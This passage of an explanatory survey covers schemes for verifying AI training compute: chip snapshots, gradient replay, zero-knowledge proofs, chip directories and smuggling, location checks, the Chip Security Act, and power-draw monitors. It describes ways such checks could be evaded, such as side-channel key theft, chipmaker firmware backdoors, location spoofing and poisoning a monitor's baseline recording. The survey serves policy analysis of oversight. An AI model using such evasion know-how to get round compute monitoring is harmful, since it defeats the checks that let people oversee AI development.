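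Each log entry covers data as the run uses it, so the method might also suit reinforcement learning, but Liu and Sharma did not test this. The method's main weakness is that its software runs on the trainer's own machines. They assume that the trainer cannot forge, copy or modify the program that signs the log, and they protect that program by making its code hard to decipher. This may be enough for the public research leaderboard they built, but a state with its own hackers and unlimited access to the machines would be much harder to keep out.

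The method in *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does not need trusted software on the trainer's machines. A customer pays a company to adapt an existing model, and a committee later replays randomly chosen parts of the work. The committee compares gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for each weight, because later processing can shrink a discrepancy before it reaches the weights. The researchers ran honest training on different processors to measure how much gradients normally vary, and the committee rejects anything outside that range.

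None of the attacks tried against OVIG succeeded. One attack, designed with knowledge of the rules, defeated Proof-of-Learning and the 2023 memorization method in at least one setting each. OVIG added 14.3 percent to the total computation and, with fixed training settings, wrongly rejected honest work less than 0.5 percent of the time. It is not designed to catch deviations too small to show up in the gradients.

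The commercial setting also makes verification easier. The customer specifies the training procedure in advance, most of the committee is honest, and the company loses a deposit if it cheats. OVIG offers no privacy for data under dispute. In the international version of Shavit's scheme, the Prover chooses its own procedure, wants to keep it secret, and may care little about losing money.

### Keeping the record secret

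Shavit would protect the Prover's secrets with a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust, with no connection to outside networks. The Prover loads the real settings, data and checkpoints into the cluster and shows that they match the hashes it reported earlier. The cluster retrains selected segments, runs the other tests, and reports only whether the transcript passed. It can then check whether the Prover followed the rules, for example by testing the final model on a benchmark. The Verifier learns the result without seeing the model or its data.

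Shavit acknowledges that such clusters may be difficult to maintain because they must approximately reproduce training done on the Prover's equipment. The Prover also needs substantial storage, since it must keep each checkpoint, which may take up terabytes, until the Verifier has checked it. Shavit suggests that the Prover could instead do the heavy recomputation in its own data center and supply extra checkpoints between those in the transcript. A smaller cluster could then check the results.

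*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, makes isolated checking its tentative first choice and keeps cryptographic proofs as an alternative in case they mature.

### The cost of cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation produced a certain result without revealing the private data behind it. A proof of an entire training run could replace both retraining and the trusted cluster. In 2023 Shavit rejected such methods as too slow for large-scale training.

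Proofs have since become much faster for inference. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which proves that a particular model produced a given response, and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. *Sable* (2026) puts its proving time at 0.56 trillionths of a second per token and per weight in use, compared with 30.2 for an earlier system called zkLLM, though FlashProve ran on a newer chip.

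*FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports a similar overhead on a model with 0.6 billion weights. Generating the output took 5.5 seconds and proving it took about 570, or 103 times as long. To limit the total overhead, the system proves at most 1 percent of responses, chosen at random. If proving training had the same relative overhead as FlashProve, proving a random 1 percent of a run would add 70 to 95 percent, compared with 14.3 percent for OVIG.

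Proofs of inference are also only a partial check for the Verifier. They could confirm a finished model's benchmark score, but not how many FLOPs or which data went into the model. Some proofs of training have the same limit. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a proof can certify only that a checkpoint reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs chosen by an auditor, and that the work this takes does not depend on the number of training steps. Proofs that the trainer used the declared data throughout take more work, because they cover the calculations in every update. Liu and Sharma cite a system of this kind that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, proving each update of a model as large as Chinchilla would take nearly two hours, and large runs involve thousands or even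 millions of updates.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, is easier to verify because the trainer can leave most of the weights fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes proofs that fail if the trainer uses forbidden data, skips an update or changes the settings.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue that the computational overhead of proving large-scale training comes from current methods and is not fundamental. In their design, the Prover commits to a specification before training and to intermediate results during it, and the proof checks the arithmetic that the chips actually performed. They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away and would slow training by less than 10 percent, but they list 13 open research and engineering problems.

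### Runs that nobody declares

Even a perfect proof of a declared run shows only how one set of weights was produced. A company could publish an accurate record of training a permitted model while training a forbidden one on other chips. Shavit makes this point about companies that voluntarily publish hashed transcripts. OVIG and *Training Witnesses* have the same limit, since both start from a run the trainer has chosen to declare.

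In Shavit's scheme, the snapshots close this gap, because an undeclared run leaves snapshots that the Prover cannot explain. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes a more direct check that no frontier training took place. It identifies a property called compartmentalization, which inference naturally has and frontier training cannot have, and describes ways to test whether a data center's work has this property without exposing confidential information. Either approach covers only the chips and data centers that the Verifier knows about.

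## Tracking chips, trusting their hardware, and later designs

The Verifier knows which chips exist from the chip-owner directory, which Shavit would build by counting chips at the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometers or below, the class used for efficient training. Inspectors could count the chips by watching the production lines, for example with continuous video of the key machines. A state trying to build a plant in secret would need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and other governments can track the trade in these machines.

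### From the factory to the owner

Chips are harder to count once they leave the factory. They leave on wafers, discs that each hold many chips, which other firms cut up and package. These firms are less concentrated than the factories, so Shavit asks for a chain of custody in which the most recent holder is responsible for anything that goes missing. When a chip reaches its final owner, the directory links its unique number to that owner.

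Owners then have to report resales and damaged chips. If a Prover reports that many of its chips have been lost or wrecked beyond recognition, the Verifier can investigate. The random inspections also test the directory, because the listed owner has to produce the chip with the right serial number. Shavit thinks data-center operators can manage this paperwork, since they buy most of the chips, and would exempt individual buyers as long as those buyers hold only a small fraction of them. An international consortium would have to run the system, because no single Verifier can monitor the whole supply chain.

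A chip directory can list every serial number correctly and still be wrong about who controls the chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that made over 90 percent of the world's advanced chips as of 2023. If the allegation is true, a perfect count at TSMC would have included those chips but assigned them to the wrong owners. Inspectors would notice if a front company could not produce a chip on request, but they would learn much less if the company kept the servers in its own building and let the real user work on them remotely.

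### Smuggling and location checks

Governments currently have nothing close to Shavit's directory. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China. He had long denied this, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, and AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying the chips leak from "our customers' customers' customer". In March, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026).

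Nvidia's dealings with one customer, Megaspeed, show the limits of relying on a seller to inspect chips. Chips often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before installation, and because a boxed chip can't take snapshots or respond to signals, somebody has to open the box to check it. Huang told the senators that Nvidia came to think Megaspeed did not want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia put the company on a no-sale list in June 2025. It has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and NPR notes that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Under Shavit's rules, refusing an inspection would itself have counted as an indication of guilt. A seller can only stop selling, which doesn't help locate the chips it has already delivered.

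Remote checks are spreading from a low base. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. It covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the roughly 20 million AI chips, of all makes, that had shipped by late 2025.

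A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the two. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is usually enough to tell one country from another but not to distinguish neighboring data centers, and it doesn't show who is using the chip. Fleet Intelligence also relies on attestation, a statement cryptographically signed by the chip, which Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips.

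Supporters and opponents of location checks disagree mostly about spoofing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls the checks unreliable and ineffective at scale. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which favors them, concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than checks built into tamper-proof hardware, but argues that the smugglers behind a large data center would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That argument is sound for attacks that need hours of laboratory work on every chip, but much weaker for a software attack, which is easy to repeat on other chips once it has worked on one.

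### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved a version on March 26, 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The act was not yet law.

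The House committee's text would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced AI chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that on-site audits are only one of about four options, any of which would be enough, and that the text calls for "periodic" rather than random audits. Rehman writes as a layperson, but the objection to periodic audits is a good one, because an owner who knows the date can move equipment before the auditors arrive. Shavit's calculation of how many chips to inspect also works only if the Prover cannot predict which chips the Verifier will inspect.

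The feasibility of tracking became a political question. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the opposite, though never in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's announcement about neoclouds, less than three weeks later, suggests Foster was right, at least for recent chips.

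Opponents also fear that the law would build weaknesses into the chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a deliberate government backdoor. An AT&T researcher found a major flaw in that chip in 1994. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* cites the bill's text, which bars reading it as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, which would disable a chip outside a permitted area. This answers the worry about a kill switch, but it does not show that the location software will be free of flaws.

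Even in its strictest form, the Act would provide only a small part of what Shavit's scheme needs. It covers chips sent abroad, so it would not affect a company training a forbidden model in the United States, and it would require checks on a chip's location but not on what the chip has computed. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the Act would require $12 million of federal spending from 2026 to 2031, too little to pay for a substantial inspectorate. Still, Shavit described the directory as a natural extension of the tracking that export controls already require, and records of this kind would be a starting point.

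### Compute outside the directory

Some chips will never be in the directory. By 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of ML chips. Shavit notes that many lack the necessary security features and that governments may be unable to upgrade or even find them. Together, these chips and consumer graphics cards limit how small a training run the scheme can reliably detect.

That limit depends on how many untracked chips one Prover can bring together. If each chip performs *a* FLOPs per day, *U* chips working for *T* days perform *U·a·T* FLOPs. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in 90 days, 135 times Chinchilla's total and nearly eight times the threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

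Shavit expected the old chips to matter less as newer ones became faster. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips in use on the day the scheme starts will supply about 15 percent of the total after two years and 6 percent after three, even if none of them wears out. This helps a Verifier who cares only about the largest runs of the day, but it doesn't help enforce a limit fixed in FLOPs, because the old chips will be just as fast as before. Delaying the scheme also increases the number of exempt chips, which was in the hundreds of thousands when Shavit wrote and would have been about 20 million by late 2025, minus any that a firmware update could bring into the scheme.

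Without fast links, consumer cards are very inefficient for the largest runs. Decentralized training, which spreads a run over many sites, weakens this protection, and Ansari lists it among the main threats. Spreading out listed chips does not by itself defeat Shavit's sampling, because they take as many snapshots in a hundred buildings as in one. But unlisted chips become harder to find. As a second safeguard, Shavit would have inspectors search data centers detected by other signals, and a hundred small sites are easier to overlook than one enormous one.

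### What the hardware has to guarantee

For the chips that are in the directory, the Verifier depends on their logs, and therefore on four properties of the hardware:

- **Signed firmware.** The chip must start only firmware that its maker has signed, and the maker must sign only versions that take snapshots. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.
- **No return to older versions.** Makers have already signed firmware that takes no snapshots, so the chip must refuse to go back to it. An owner might also put off the update until just before an inspection, and to prevent this the chip may have to attest at an earlier date that it has updated.
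- **Protected keys.** The chip signs its reports with a secret key. In a side-channel attack, someone works out the key from physical traces of the chip's operation, such as its power use, and can then forge the reports.
- **A fixed identity.** If owners could change a chip's serial number, they could show inspectors an innocent chip in place of the one requested.

If a chip lacks the circuits for attestation, Shavit proposes permanently attaching it to a host processor that has them and letting the host manage the logging.

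Shavit accepts the general view among hardware-security specialists that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat both its attestation and its firmware checks. The Prover has that access for months at a time and, if it is a state, also has laboratories. Shavit therefore proposes inspecting the chips for damage afterwards. Most physical attacks leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide from inspectors, especially if the maker adds packaging that reveals any attempt to open it. Inspectors need to find only one altered chip to expose the run, just as they need only one snapshot.

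Suppose a Prover disables logging on every chip in a forbidden run, and an inspector who examines an altered chip notices the damage with probability q. The chance that a single inspection succeeds is then the run's share of the Prover's chips multiplied by q. Here q replaces the chance of finding a snapshot, which was 0.95 with Shavit's settings. If inspectors notice only half of all alterations, the Verifier needs almost twice as many inspections. If an attack leaves no mark, no number of inspections will help. Some side-channel attacks leave no mark because the attacker only measures the chip from outside, so inspection cannot make up for poorly protected keys.

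A chipmaker that colludes with the Prover is even harder to deal with. It writes and signs the firmware, so it could include a hidden way to turn off the logging. The signature would still be genuine and the chip would be undamaged. Rival states have good reason to worry about this, since each may suspect that the other has influence over its own manufacturers.

Shavit's partial remedy is to publish the design of the hardware root of trust, the part of the chip that guards the keys and checks the firmware, so that a suspicious Verifier can search it for backdoors. Google's OpenTitan project had produced one such open design by 2023, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt another, called Caliptra. Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it. Shavit calls supply-chain sabotage a major global problem and leaves a full solution outside the paper's scope.

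### Later hardware designs

Later proposals share many of these parts but often use them differently. In 2024 James Petrie proposed firmware licensing, in which a chip stops working unless a regulator keeps renewing its license. Much like Shavit's scheme, it needs signed firmware, protection against reinstalling older versions, and secure memory, and a firmware update could deliver it to chips already in use. Shavit's chips record what happened so that inspectors can act on it later, whereas a regulator can cut off a licensed chip. This gives the regulator a quicker remedy, but also a power that many buyers would refuse to accept. Petrie's design is also open to physical attack.

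Petrie and colleagues proposed another parallel design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, in 2025. A separate processor monitors the AI chip and can enforce rules on it, and a tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both. The design is open, as Shavit wanted for the root of trust, and the rules can change after the chip is sold. It does more than snapshots to prevent violations, but it requires new hardware, so it would not cover chips already in service.

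Mauricio Baker, who wrote the companion study on nuclear arms control, and four colleagues took a different approach in their July 2025 report, "Six Layers". The report keeps security features on the chip as one layer and adds two layers of monitoring devices outside it: network taps, and sensors for signals such as power. The other three layers rely on people, for example through whistleblower programs. Each layer is meant to work largely without the others.

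This is an important change from Shavit's scheme, which fails if any link in its chain of guarantees fails. If three independent layers would each catch a violation half the time, the Prover escapes all three only one time in eight. That figure assumes the layers are independent, and a state that controls the building, the network and the staff might defeat several together. But a colluding chipmaker, which could defeat Shavit's scheme by itself, would not control a sensor that somebody else built. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of these tools do not exist yet or have not faced serious attack.

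### Measuring the supply current

Kimpson (2026) tested one of the outside sensors, a Rogowski coil, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The coil is a loop that fits around a cable and measures the electric current without touching the circuit. Kimpson used it to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU (the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI) while the GPU was idle, training or running a finished model.

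Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to permitted work (idling and inference) and used it to flag anything that looked different. The Verifier therefore doesn't need examples of forbidden training or to guess how a Prover might disguise it. The model flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of training, including training hidden by five evasion strategies. When the GPU alternated between declared inference and hidden training, continuous monitoring detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

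This is better evidence than the earlier results from cooperative operators, because Kimpson tried to fool the monitor. At the same rate, 100,000 GPUs would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, which could be a nuisance. But a large training run should set off thousands of monitors together, so the Verifier could ignore isolated alarms.

The monitor learns from a recording of permitted work, and that recording is its weak point. When Kimpson left out the idle periods, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of declared idle time, an obvious error. When the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could learn to treat training as normal, then miss later training while raising no alarm on declared work. The Verifier would have to supervise the recording closely or make it on equipment the Prover does not control.

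### Inference only, or permitted training

Shavit's scheme is meant to distinguish permitted training runs from forbidden ones, but Kimpson's monitor can only detect whether a chip is training at all. The slow network connections that Scher and Thiergart favor and the tests for compartmentalization have the same limitation. All three methods suit an agreement under which most chips may only run finished models.

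Such an agreement spares the Verifier from reading training transcripts, repeating any training or running a trusted cluster, and it reveals less about the Prover's methods. Much of the evidence can come from devices outside the chip, which reduces the need to trust the chipmaker. This may be all the Verifier needs to check a temporary halt to large-scale training.

Limiting chips to inference stops useful training along with the dangerous kind, unless the useful training continues in exempt facilities, which need some other form of checking. Training and inference are also hard to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at tasks are inference, even though they become its training data. Chips that pass every inference-only test could be generating this data for a training run somewhere else.

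Shavit's design is meant to let governments distinguish harmful training from beneficial training, so that fear of the harmful kind does not lead them to suppress the beneficial kind. Shavit's example is the October 2022 US export controls, which denied China high-performance chips partly because of concern about weapons and human rights abuses. Shavit suggests that if the two governments could agree on acceptable uses and verify them, they might avoid further restrictions or reverse some existing ones. An inference-only rule would offer China much less, since China could not use the chips to train even a harmless medical model. Governments could also combine the two approaches, with inference-only checks on most chips and full transcripts for the few clusters permitted to train.

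### How ready the tools are

The available tools mostly solve the easier problems. Some Nvidia customers already use location checks, but cryptographic proof of training is still immature, and the evidence for Kimpson's monitor comes from hours of recordings rather than years of use in hostile data centers. In 2023, Shavit advised starting before any treaty exists. Chipmakers could add the security features, which are good practice anyway and help protect expensive models from theft. Willing companies could rehearse physical inspections with governments and nonprofits to find out what they cost. Makers of secure hardware usually need several rounds of design to find the worst flaws, and every chip sold in the meantime adds to the stock that the scheme cannot cover.
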